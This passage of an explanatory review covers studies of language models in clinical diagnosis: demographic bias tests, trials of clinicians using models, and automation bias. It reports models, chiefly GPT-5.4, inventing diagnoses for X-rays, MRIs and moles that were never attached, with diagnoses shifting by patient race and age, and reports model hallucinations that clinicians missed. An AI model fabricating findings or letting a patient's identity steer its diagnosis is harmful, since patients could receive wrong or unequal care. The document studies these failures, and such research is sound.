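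The risk of mistaking noise for bias is greater with lists of diagnoses. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) counts a mismatch if even one diagnosis appears on only the male or only the female patient's list. Two runs of an identical prompt could easily produce such a mismatch. To separate bias from noise, researchers need to know how often the lists differ when nothing about the patient has changed.

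### Diagnoses based on race and age alone

Asadi and colleagues found that models describe images they never received. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) tested whether the diagnosis a model invents for a missing image depends on who the patient is, using an extreme form of the counterfactual test that removes everything except the patient's identity.

One researcher asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain MRI or a skin mole, but attached no image. Twelve versions of each prompt began with a description such as "I am a 65-year-old white man", covering every combination of two ages, two sexes and three racial labels (white, Black and brown). A thirteenth version gave no description. Running each version 100 times produced 11,700 responses (3 models × 3 image types × 13 versions × 100 runs).

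The models invented a diagnosis in 18% of responses and declined in the rest, according to the university's account of the work, *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026). A rough count from the figures in Vohra's paper puts the rate at nearly half for GPT-5.4, about 4% for Claude and under 1% for Gemini.

GPT-5.4's diagnoses changed with the description. The table gives its most common diagnosis for four of the twelve patients, with the share of 100 responses that named it.

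| Patient | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI | Skin mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man, 32 | Collapsed lung, 54% | Multiple sclerosis, 70% | Harmless mole, 47% |
| Black man, 32 | Sarcoidosis, 77% | Neurosarcoidosis, 34% | Harmless mole, 43% |
| White man, 65 | Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, 41% | Glioma, 63% | Melanoma, 40% |
| Black man, 65 | Sarcoidosis, 34% | Meningioma, 38% | Seborrhoeic keratosis, 58% |

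Sarcoidosis is an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, and neurosarcoidosis is the same disease in the nervous system. Gliomas and meningiomas are tumours, while seborrhoeic keratosis is a harmless growth. The older white man therefore received a cancer diagnosis and the older Black man a diagnosis of something harmless, though the same photograph was missing in both cases.

Claude declined far more often. It refused all 100 requests about a mole when the prompt did not describe the patient, but diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 when the patient was a 65-year-old white man. When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", Claude refused every time. GPT-5.4 kept its usual diagnosis when he made the same change in a prompt about another patient. A hospital that tested Claude with only one of those phrases could reach the wrong conclusion about it.

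Vohra's experiment can't show whether the models followed stereotypes or real differences in how common the diseases are, since melanoma is more common in older white men and sarcoidosis in Black Americans. But a missing image provides no findings, so the odds in the formula above should stay the same. Sapio cites an estimate that fewer than one in 10,000 moles become melanoma. The right starting figure is probably higher because people tend to photograph the moles that worry them, but it would have to be enormously higher to make melanoma the most likely diagnosis.

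A clinician may miss the problem if her screen shows only part of the response. Each response had separate fields for the diagnosis and the reasoning. In 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma responses, the reasoning field included a note that the image was missing, but the diagnosis field still contained a disease. A clinician who read the reasoning could catch this error. If the hospital's software copied only the diagnosis field into the record, she would see a melanoma diagnosis without the warning.

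### Why checking one case at a time misses bias

Sometimes a model's response shows that it relied on the patient's identity. One of Claude's responses gave the diagnosis as sarcoidosis, "suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern", wording that should alert any reviewer. Omar and colleagues call this explicit bias. In implicit bias, the recommendation changes with the patient's group, but the text never mentions it.

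Suppose a doctor reviews the model's plan for a man who lives in a shelter and has palpitations. The plan includes a mental health assessment, which she approves because he sleeps badly and seems anxious. An hour later she reviews the plan for an office worker with the same symptoms. It doesn't include a mental health assessment, and she approves that too, because palpitations don't usually require one. Both decisions are defensible, and she never sees what the model would have recommended if the office worker had lived in the shelter and the other man had not.

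She could look for a pattern across her patients, but she would need a great many of them. Suppose the model refers 50% of one group and 45% of another, and the two groups are equally ill. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two referral rates. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when no real difference exists, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The squared sum is about 7.85, so:

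n = 7.85 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The comparison needs about 1,560 patients in each group, or 3,120 in all. A doctor who sees ten suitable patients a day, split evenly between the groups, would have to keep a careful tally for 312 working days. Even then, she could not attribute the gap to the model if one group was sicker than the other. A hospital can pool the records of many doctors, but it also runs short of patients when it studies combinations of sex and race. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studies such combinations in emergency triage.

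Counterfactual cases usually require far fewer. Patients vary a great deal in how much they need a referral, and that variation hides a small gap between two separate groups. In a counterfactual pair, both versions describe the same illness, so most of the variation cancels out. Only the pairs in which the model changes its answer carry information about the gap. The approximate number of pairs needed is:

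n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

In this formula, g is the gap between the two referral rates and d is the share of pairs in which the two versions get different answers. Suppose the model refers only the first version in 7% of pairs and only the second in 2%. The gap is still 5 percentage points, d is 9%, and the test needs about 275 cases, each submitted twice. This advantage shrinks if the model's answers vary at random. If the answers to the two versions were as unrelated as answers for two different patients, d would be about 50% and the test would again need about 1,560 pairs.

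A hospital or vendor can run such a test in an afternoon, before any patient is involved. A clinician could also resubmit a single case with the patient's identity changed, but she would learn little from one pair, because the answer might have changed even if she had resubmitted the case unchanged.

A test that compares only final diagnoses could miss unequal care before the diagnosis. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI systems, including some built on GPT-5.6 Sol, on 96 real cardiology admissions, giving them the evidence as it arrived. Of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. Chen and colleagues did not compare patient groups, but they note that their method could reveal whether matched patients reach the same diagnosis by different routes.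 For example, a model might order an urgent scan on the first day for one patient and on the third day for the other.

Girish Nadkarni, a senior author of the Mount Sinai study, told Down To Earth that clinicians should review the models' output, especially for vulnerable groups. Review helps with a plainly unnecessary psychiatric referral, which a doctor can cancel. It helps less when the model leaves out a scan that a richer patient would have been offered, because the doctor sees no recommendation to question.

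### What happens to bias once a clinician decides

Patients are affected by the decision the clinician makes, which may differ from the model's recommendation. If clinicians follow the model in a share a of cases, equally often for both groups, and use their own judgement in the rest, then roughly:

final gap = a × model's gap + (1 − a) × clinicians' own gap

Suppose the model's gap is 5 percentage points and clinicians follow its recommendations 80% of the time. If their own decisions are fair, the final gap is 4 points, so they have adopted most of the model's bias. If their own gap is 10 points in the same direction, the final gap is 6. An unbiased model would have reduced those clinicians' gap from 10 points to 2.

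Clinicians can also turn fair advice into unequal care if they trust it more for some patients. Suppose a model recommends referral for half the patients in each of two groups, and clinicians approve 90% of those referrals in one group and 80% in the other. If they make no other referrals, 45% of the first group and 40% of the second see a specialist.

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, studied how GPT-4's advice affects such gaps. They showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. Each physician was randomly assigned to see either a white man or a Black woman, and both actors followed the same script. The physicians answered four questions about triage, risk and treatment, then could change each answer after seeing advice from GPT-4. For the first two questions,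 the researchers gave everyone the same advice, prepared in advance. For the other two, the physicians could ask the model whatever they liked.

Average scores rose by about 18 percentage points in both groups, from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. Goh and colleagues conclude that the advice improved decisions without introducing or worsening bias. The advice didn't remove the existing gap between the groups, which was 16 points before the advice and 15 after it.

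The new trial found better decisions for the Black woman, which was surprising because an earlier study with the same videos had found bias in physicians' answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching them on a video call. The two patients also differed in both race and sex, so the trial can't separate the effects of each. With one case and 25 physicians in each group, it could easily have missed a modest difference in how much the advice helped.

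The trial also can't show whether clinicians correct a biased model, because GPT-4's advice wasn't biased. Its suggestions stayed similar when the researchers varied the patient's race and gender in the prompt. To test correction, a trial would have to give some clinicians advice that differed unjustifiably between patient groups, then compare their final decisions with those of clinicians who received fair advice or none. A trial described as testing "biased" advice may not do this. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, for instance, "biased" means systematically wrong.

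A clinician's bias can also affect the advice itself. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 61 published cases, with and without a clinician's list of possible diagnoses. When the models had seen an expert's list, 93.5% of their answers shared at least three diagnoses with it, compared with 65.8% when they had not. The researchers did not test for demographic bias, but this effect, which they call steering, could reinforce a clinician's stereotype. If she suspects drug use because of a patient's race and mentions it in the prompt, the model may put drug use on its list, and she may take that as independent confirmation.

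## Do clinicians diagnose better with a language model?

A clinician who takes the model's answer as confirmation of her own hunch may feel surer without being right more often. To find out whether models improve diagnosis, researchers score the answers of clinicians alone, the model alone, and clinicians who use the model. Suppose that out of 100 cases the clinicians diagnose 70 correctly, the model 85, and the clinicians with the model 75. Three comparisons follow:

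clinician with model − clinician alone = 75 − 70 = +5

clinician with model − model alone = 75 − 85 = −10

model alone − clinician alone = 85 − 70 = +15

These results support the claims that the model helps doctors, that doctors make the model worse, and that the model beats doctors. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors would benefit should look at the gain of 5 when doctors use the model. The loss of 10 when doctors are added to the model matters most for oversight. A reviewing clinician is supposed to remove the model's errors, but here the pair makes more errors than the model alone. The model's lead of 15 over unaided doctors shows how much it could contribute, but not how much of that contribution reaches the patient.

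### Fifty doctors with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 50 US doctors at the end of 2023. The doctors came from general specialties, and about half were still in training. Each had an hour to work through up to six vignettes describing real patients. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual sources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, while the others had only their usual sources. The cases had never been made public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

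For each case, the doctors filled in a grid with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, their final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in gave one point for each plausible diagnosis, up to two for the findings that supported it and up to two for the findings against it. Across the three diagnoses, the findings could earn up to 12 points, compared with two for the final diagnosis. Goh and colleagues chose this grid to measure the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer.

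The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial did not show that access to the model helped. Doctors with GPT-4 took a median of 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 for those without it, but times varied too much to show that the model made doctors faster.

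The researchers also gave GPT-4 the cases directly, three times each. Its median score was 92%, and after adjustment it scored 16 points higher than the doctors without a model. The interval around that difference is wide, from 2 to 30 points, partly because the comparison rests on only six cases.

### Why a better reasoner barely helped

GPT-4 scored 92% when it was given the whole case and a prompt that the researchers had refined over several attempts. The doctors wrote their own prompts and decided what to ask. A doctor who typed "causes of a lacy rash" would have received a much less useful answer than the one the graders scored. The trial therefore can't show that the doctors saw excellent advice and ignored it.

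Goh and colleagues consider this a likely explanation and suggest that hospitals either train doctors to write prompts or build tested prompts into their software. Of the 25 doctors with access to the tool, nine had used it once or never, and only three used it every week. Doctors who used it at least monthly gained more, about 5 points, but the interval from −7 to 16 is too wide to support a firm conclusion.

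The grid may also explain part of the gap. A model can list findings for every diagnosis in seconds, while a doctor who has recognised the disease may leave parts of the grid blank. Some of GPT-4's lead could therefore reflect fuller answers rather than better diagnoses. On the final diagnosis alone, doctors with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of a correct answer, but the confidence interval of 0.7 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether GPT-4 helped.

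People without medical training lose far more of a model's accuracy when they use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 1,298 members of the public to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they liked. Participants worked through medical scenarios, naming the likely condition and deciding what kind of care to seek.

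Given the scenarios directly, the models identified the conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who chose their own source of information. The models alone chose the right care in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in less than 44.2%.

Accuracy was at least 60 percentage points lower when people used the model than when it worked alone. Some of that loss could occur when a person leaves out an important symptom, and some when the model lists the right condition but the person picks another. Clinicians should lose less at both stages because they know which symptoms to enter and can judge the list. Still, a hospital can learn little from a model's score on complete cases about the answers its staff will get to hurried questions. In the same study, tests with simulated patients did not predict these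 failures, so developers can't safely replace human users with software in testing.

### What the pooled trials add

A trial of 50 doctors can easily miss a modest benefit. Feuerriegel and his co-authors combined 15 studies published between January 2020 and June 2025, with 498 physicians and 7,274 case evaluations. They expressed the benefit as Hedges' g, which puts different scoring systems on one scale:

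g ≈ (average score with the model − average score without it) / standard deviation of the scores

Their pooled value was 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, a random assisted answer would score higher than a random unassisted one about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no benefit.

This is compatible with the 2024 result. Goh and colleagues planned their trial assuming a standard deviation of about 16 points, so a g of 0.20 would be a gain of roughly 3 points. They designed the trial to detect a gain of 8 points, and would have needed about six times as many doctors to detect a gain of 3 reliably.

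The average also hides large differences between users. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those with a model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model identified the disease and none of the others did. A student who has never seen a disease has much more to gain from a list that includes it than a specialist who would have thought of it anyway.

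Two further reviews from 2026, by Wang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, reached similar conclusions, according to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI Consilium*. Clinicians with a model did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis, but the size of the benefit varied with the model, the study design and the cases. The risks of bias within studies and of publication bias were both substantial. Publication bias, which arises when researchers or journals are less likely to publish disappointing results, would make the pooled benefit look larger than it is.

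The evidence that clinicians using a model outperform the model alone is much weaker. Bokov and colleagues describe a trial of treatment decisions in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher and took longer than doctors without it, but did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues had a similar result for diagnosis.

Reviews suggest that human–AI teams often fail to outperform the better of the two working alone. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* summarises an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, not all of them medical. People with AI outperformed people alone in 85% of the studies, but on average the pair did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 health care studies and found that teams outperformed both the clinician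 and the AI less often than expected. There are exceptions, including a study described in UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx*, in which a clinician and a single model together were more accurate than either alone.

### When specialists saw the model's full answer

The doctors in the 2024 trial may never have seen an answer as good as the one GPT-4 gave the researchers. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by showing doctors the finished output of a system called PULSE. They tested it on 82 real and difficult cases in endocrinology, the field of hormone disorders.

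PULSE combines a medically trained language model with a search of PubMed, a database of medical research. It lists possible diagnoses for the same case eight times, at a high temperature so that the lists differ. It then merges different names for the same disease, keeps the ten strongest candidates and retrieves up to 20 abstracts for each. Finally, it summarises the findings relevant to the patient and produces its final diagnoses at a low temperature.

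Each doctor gave one main diagnosis and three alternatives. Another model, GPT-5.1, checked these diagnoses against the reference standard that experts had agreed on. The table shows how often the main diagnosis was correct.

| Who made the diagnosis | Main diagnosis correct |
|---|---|
| Residents alone (average) | 23.4% |
| Junior specialists alone (average) | 34.6% |
| PULSE alone | 57.3% |
| One senior specialist alone | 65.9% |
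| Five junior specialists, who revised their diagnoses after seeing PULSE's output | 47.6–56.1% |
| Three junior specialists, who saw PULSE's output from the start | 45.1–59.8% |
| Three residents, who saw PULSE's output from the start | 48.8–62.2% |

Residents using PULSE did at least twice as well as the average resident without it. But all five specialists who revised their diagnoses scored lower than PULSE alone, and no one using PULSE matched the senior specialist working alone. The best resident beat PULSE by only four cases out of 82. The senior specialist's lead over PULSE was not statistically significant, and one person can't represent all senior endocrinologists.

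PULSE named the correct disease in 47 cases. Based on the study's percentages, each of the five specialists who revised their work still gave a wrong main diagnosis in 4 to 10 of those cases, even though they could see the correct answer. Each of the six doctors who had PULSE from the start did so in 6 to 20 cases. The doctors may have had sensible reasons to prefer another diagnosis.

The doctors' judgement added little in the other 35 cases, which PULSE got wrong. Each of the five specialists ended with the correct diagnosis in at most three of them. Huang and colleagues report that doctors rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis when PULSE was wrong, so the specialists had probably missed most of these diseases on their own as well, which left them unable to correct PULSE.

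Whether advice helps a particular doctor depends on how often she was right to begin with:

accuracy with advice = a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × c

Here a is a doctor's accuracy before the advice, c is the share of her wrong diagnoses that she corrects afterwards, and m is the share of her correct diagnoses that she gives up for a wrong one. The five specialists corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their errors. If m were 10%, a figure chosen for illustration, a specialist with a = 35% and c = 35% would improve to about 54% accuracy. With the same c and m, a doctor who was right in 90% of her cases would fall to about 85%, because she has few errors to correct and many correct diagnoses to lose. Results from rare diseases therefore don't transfer to a clinic where doctors mostly see conditions they recognise.

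PULSE's own errors suggest the same risk. It tended to choose elaborate explanations without enough evidence. For example, it misdiagnosed familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited form of high cholesterol, as its rarer and more severe homozygous form. It also favoured cancer diagnoses, and could attribute a patient's high blood calcium to a tumour rather than to prolonged immobility.

The experiment probably overstates the benefit of PULSE's advice. The five specialists had already worked on every case once, and no comparison group took a second look without PULSE, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

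### The model alone against physicians

Many of the largest headline figures come from studies in which doctors and the model work separately. *Science* published two such studies in 2026. The first appeared on 30 April, and Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) had released an early version as a preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. The study tested a preview of OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, on real emergency department records. The model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

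These records were messier than teaching cases. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told NPR that the model works with "the messy real-world data of the emergency department", in a report carried by Michigan Public as *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). However, the study compared the model with two experienced physicians who worked from the same written records. They could not look at the patients or ask them questions, which normally gives an emergency department doctor an advantage over a program that reads text.

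The second *Science* study, published in October 2026, tested Microsoft's MAI-DxO. This system uses a simulated panel of experts to direct a model through a diagnosis step by step, deciding what to ask about the patient's history, which tests to order and when to stop. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) reports an accuracy of 83.2% for the system on 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for doctors. On 325 cases from a database of emergency visits, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The estimated cost of the system's tests was between a third and a half of that of the doctors' tests.

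Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, describes the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. That is true of the journal cases, where the ratio is 2.3, but not of the emergency cases, where it is 1.7. The journal publishes cases because they are puzzling, and a generalist would normally call a specialist for one, but the doctors in the study had only textbooks and the internet. Published cases may also have been in a model's training text, a problem that Goh and colleagues avoided by using unpublished ones. Both points could help explain the wider gap on the journal cases.

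Tests of newer models don't always compare them with doctors. In October 2026, Bokov and colleagues had eight models write second opinions on *New England Journal of Medicine* cases. They used physicians' ratings of 110 cases to calibrate another model as a judge, then used it to score the remaining 190. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first on every component, including factual grounding and safety. The researchers ranked the models against each other, but didn't ask doctors to write opinions for comparison or to use the models' opinions on a patient.

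### What a written case leaves out

The doctors in the 2024 trial worked from vignettes, so someone else had already taken the history, examined the patient and decided which findings were worth recording. The researchers made the cases harder by replacing telltale terms with plain descriptions, so that "livedo reticularis" became a purple, red, lacy rash, but the vignette still described the rash. In a clinic, a doctor has to ask the patient to roll up a trouser leg to see it, and a model has that information only if she then types it in.

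Language models may perform worse early in a diagnosis than at the final answer. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) cites an evaluation in which several models did better on some final diagnosis and management tasks than on differential diagnosis with incomplete information. Clinicians usually need the most help at this early stage, when they have many possible diagnoses and must choose what to ask next.

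MAI-DxO had to ask for information one step at a time, which is closer to real clinical work. Dominic King of Microsoft AI explained the design by saying, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." But a second AI agent answered the system's questions from existing records, which contain only what earlier clinicians asked about and wrote down. The system therefore didn't have to deal with patients who become confused, play down their drinking or mention chest pain only as they are leaving.

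The doctors also worked without time pressure. Those with GPT-4 spent almost nine minutes on a typical case, without interruptions and with instructions to put quality before speed. AHRQ notes that time pressure strengthens automation bias, but a hurried doctor might also gain more from the model because she has less time to think.

A vignette ends with the diagnosis, but a real doctor who is unsure often waits to see how the symptoms change. She might send a patient with vague abdominal pain home, ask him to return in two days and change her mind if the pain has moved. The patient's outcome can therefore depend on whether she corrects a wrong first guess at that visit and whether anyone acts on a correct one. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than patient outcomes. Microsoft's researchers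 next plan to test MAI-DxO in the emergency department waiting rooms of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where it would help decide which patients need care first.

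## Do clinicians notice when the model is wrong?

The five specialists who revised their diagnoses after seeing PULSE's output rarely corrected its mistakes, but the cases were difficult hormone disorders and the specialists may not have had a better answer. Many errors in everyday output are simpler, such as an outdated vaccine schedule or a scan finding that isn't in any report, and a competent clinician knows enough to catch them. Researchers test how often clinicians do so by planting errors in a model's output, or recording the ones it makes on its own, and checking whether clinicians catch them during review.

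### How errors get past a reviewer

The number of errors that reach patients depends on the model and on the reviewer:

errors that pass review = N × e × (1 − d)

The number of errors that remain after clinicians review a model's outputs is N × e × (1 − d), where N is the number of outputs reviewed, e is the share that contain an error, and d is the detection rate, the share of those errors that clinicians notice and correct. For example, if clinicians review 1,000 outputs and 5% contain an error, there are 50 errors. About 42 remain if clinicians detect 15.8% of them (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.842), and 5 remain if they detect 90%. The formula covers only errors that a reader could find in a single output, so it leaves out bias that shows only when someone compares patients.

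A better model lowers the error rate (e), but it may also lower the detection rate (d) if clinicians become complacent. Suppose a developer halves the error rate from 5% to 2.5%, and the detection rate then falls from 60% to 20%. Clinicians would miss 20 errors per 1,000 outputs both before and after the improvement. If detection fell by less, patients would still benefit from the better model.

A model's false sentences read as smoothly as its true ones, so a clinician has to check them against something else, such as the patient's record, a reference work or her own opinion. If she hadn't formed an opinion before reading the model's answer, a plausible answer gives her no reason to look for another.

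Checking a note against the record also takes time. If the note has 30 sentences and each takes 20 seconds to check, the review takes ten minutes, which may be longer than the clinician would have needed to write it. A busy clinician will probably check only the sentences that look odd and miss the plausible errors.

### Junior clinicians and GPT-4o's hallucinations

In a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, which Ashoo summarises, junior clinicians worked through simulated encounters with medical information from GPT-4o. They detected 15.8% of its hallucinations, the figure shown in the illustration, and about 13% of the clinicians found none.

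Clinicians were no better at detecting the model's errors when the clinical stakes were higher. A doctor can know that a mistake would be dangerous, as it would be for a patient in intensive care, without knowing which sentence contains one.

Ashoo gives neither the number of clinicians nor the rule for deciding whether someone had detected a hallucination. That rule could greatly change the result. A clinician who silently ignored a false statement and treated the patient correctly would count as a failure if she had to flag the statement, but as a success if the researchers scored her treatment plan. Ashoo also cautions that results from junior clinicians in simulations don't apply to experienced physicians. The figure is better read as a warning of how low detection can fall than as the rate a hospital should expect.

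### Errors in drafted messages to patients

Experienced doctors also miss errors in routine work. In 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and edit them where necessary. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the serious errors in four of the drafts. One draft misspelled a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

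In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed four AI-generated drafts containing errors and, on average, missed about two-thirds of the errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians. Only five flagged a child's ketoacidosis, and one corrected all four drafts.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in place. A hospital that uses edits as evidence that its doctors review the drafts would therefore count some of these failures as successful reviews.

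In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. They could compare the draft with the patient's message, which may have helped them notice omissions even though an omission leaves nothing in the draft to question. The study included only four errors, too few to show much about which kinds are easier to find.

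Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have caused a "vigilance decrement", a gradual loss of attention. The study had no comparison group that saw more or fewer errors, so it can't confirm this. If the explanation is right, detection could be worse in a clinic, where serious errors are probably much rarer than four in 18 drafts.

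### Doctors who followed wrong diagnostic advice

A careful reader can correct a faulty message, but wrong advice on a diagnosis is harder to resist because the doctor may not know the answer herself. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial between June and August 2025, published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026 as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically.

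Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could use their usual sources and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from then scored the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps.

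In the preprint, physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The difference after adjustment was 14.0 percentage points. Physicians put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, but the model's advice contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed advice lowered the share of correct first diagnoses by about 29 percentage points in those three cases, twice the overall gap of 14.4. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of each group consulted the model, so some physicians never saw the flawed advice. If their accuracy was unaffected, the drop among those who consulted the model was about 41 points (29 ÷ 0.7).

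The control group also had advice from GPT-4o, and that advice was correct. The trial therefore compares wrong advice with right advice, and the gap between the groups combines two effects:

right advice − wrong advice = (right advice − no advice) + (no advice − wrong advice)

Without a third group that worked unaided, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from right advice helping and how much from wrong advice doing harm. If physicians would have scored 80% on these cases without a model, right advice added about 5 points and wrong advice removed about 7. But if they would have scored only 73%, wrong advice did almost no harm and the gap comes from the benefit of right advice.

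The trial also had no untrained group. Every participant had taken the AI training course, so the trial shows only that trained physicians remained vulnerable to automation bias. It doesn't support Ashoo's reading that the training made no difference.

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 111 medical students saw correct AI explanations, misleading ones, or, in the control group, none. Misleading explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant gain over the control group. The harm from misleading explanations may not extend to experienced clinicians, who have more knowledge to check them against.

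### When a citation seems to support the wrong answer

Clinicians who commit to an answer before they see the model's have something to compare it with. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, an August 2026 preprint by Chanda, Wies and colleagues, describes an experiment in which physicians answered first. The 46 participants were dermatology physicians from 21 countries, and 20 had at least ten years' experience after residency.

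Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the physician saw a response from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then uses the model Llama 4 Scout to write an answer with citations. The physician judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed her own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of them (64.6%). Whether they kept it depended heavily on the citations. They did so in 23 of 25 decisions when no source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did.

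Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supportive citations at random, so physicians who were already persuaded by an answer may have read its source generously, even though the researchers told them to judge the sources separately from the answer. The groups are also small, at 23 and 25 decisions. Even so, the result is a problem for the common advice to check the references, because a physician can open the source, find a passage that seems to fit and still accept a wrong answer.

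When the physician was wrong at first, CORA was right and no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, she adopted the correct answer in only 17 of 50 decisions. Doctors who distrust poorly supported advice will resist more of the model's errors, but they will also reject advice that could have corrected their own.

An independent answer protects the patient only if it is right. The study's counts imply that the physician and CORA both started with a wrong answer in 44 decisions, and that none of the 44 ended with a right answer.

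### How much experience helps

Researchers saw the same pattern in radiology before language models were widely used. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying breast findings. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

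*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test with 20 radiology residents. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 15 breast imaging cases as text reports, and two radiologists checked them. Each report ended with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was deliberately wrong in half of the residents' evaluations. The table shows how often readers in the two studies gave the right answer.

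| Readers | Answer scored | With right advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced radiologists | BI-RADS category | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced radiologists | BI-RADS category | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced radiologists | BI-RADS category | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| 10 early-stage residents | Next step for the patient | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| 10 advanced residents | Next step for the patient | 90.7% | 89.3% |

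In both studies, the more experienced readers resisted wrong advice better. Among early-stage residents, the gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice was widest in cancer cases, where they chose the right next step 92.0% of the time with a correct risk estimate and 48.0% with a wrong one. They had some doubts about the wrong estimates, giving them a median confidence score of 3 out of 5, but often followed them anyway. Advanced residents gave the wrong estimates a median score of 1.

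Experience can't be the whole explanation. The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to the Radiological Society of North America's release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Residents in their fourth or fifth year, with far less practice, hardly changed their decisions when the advice was wrong.

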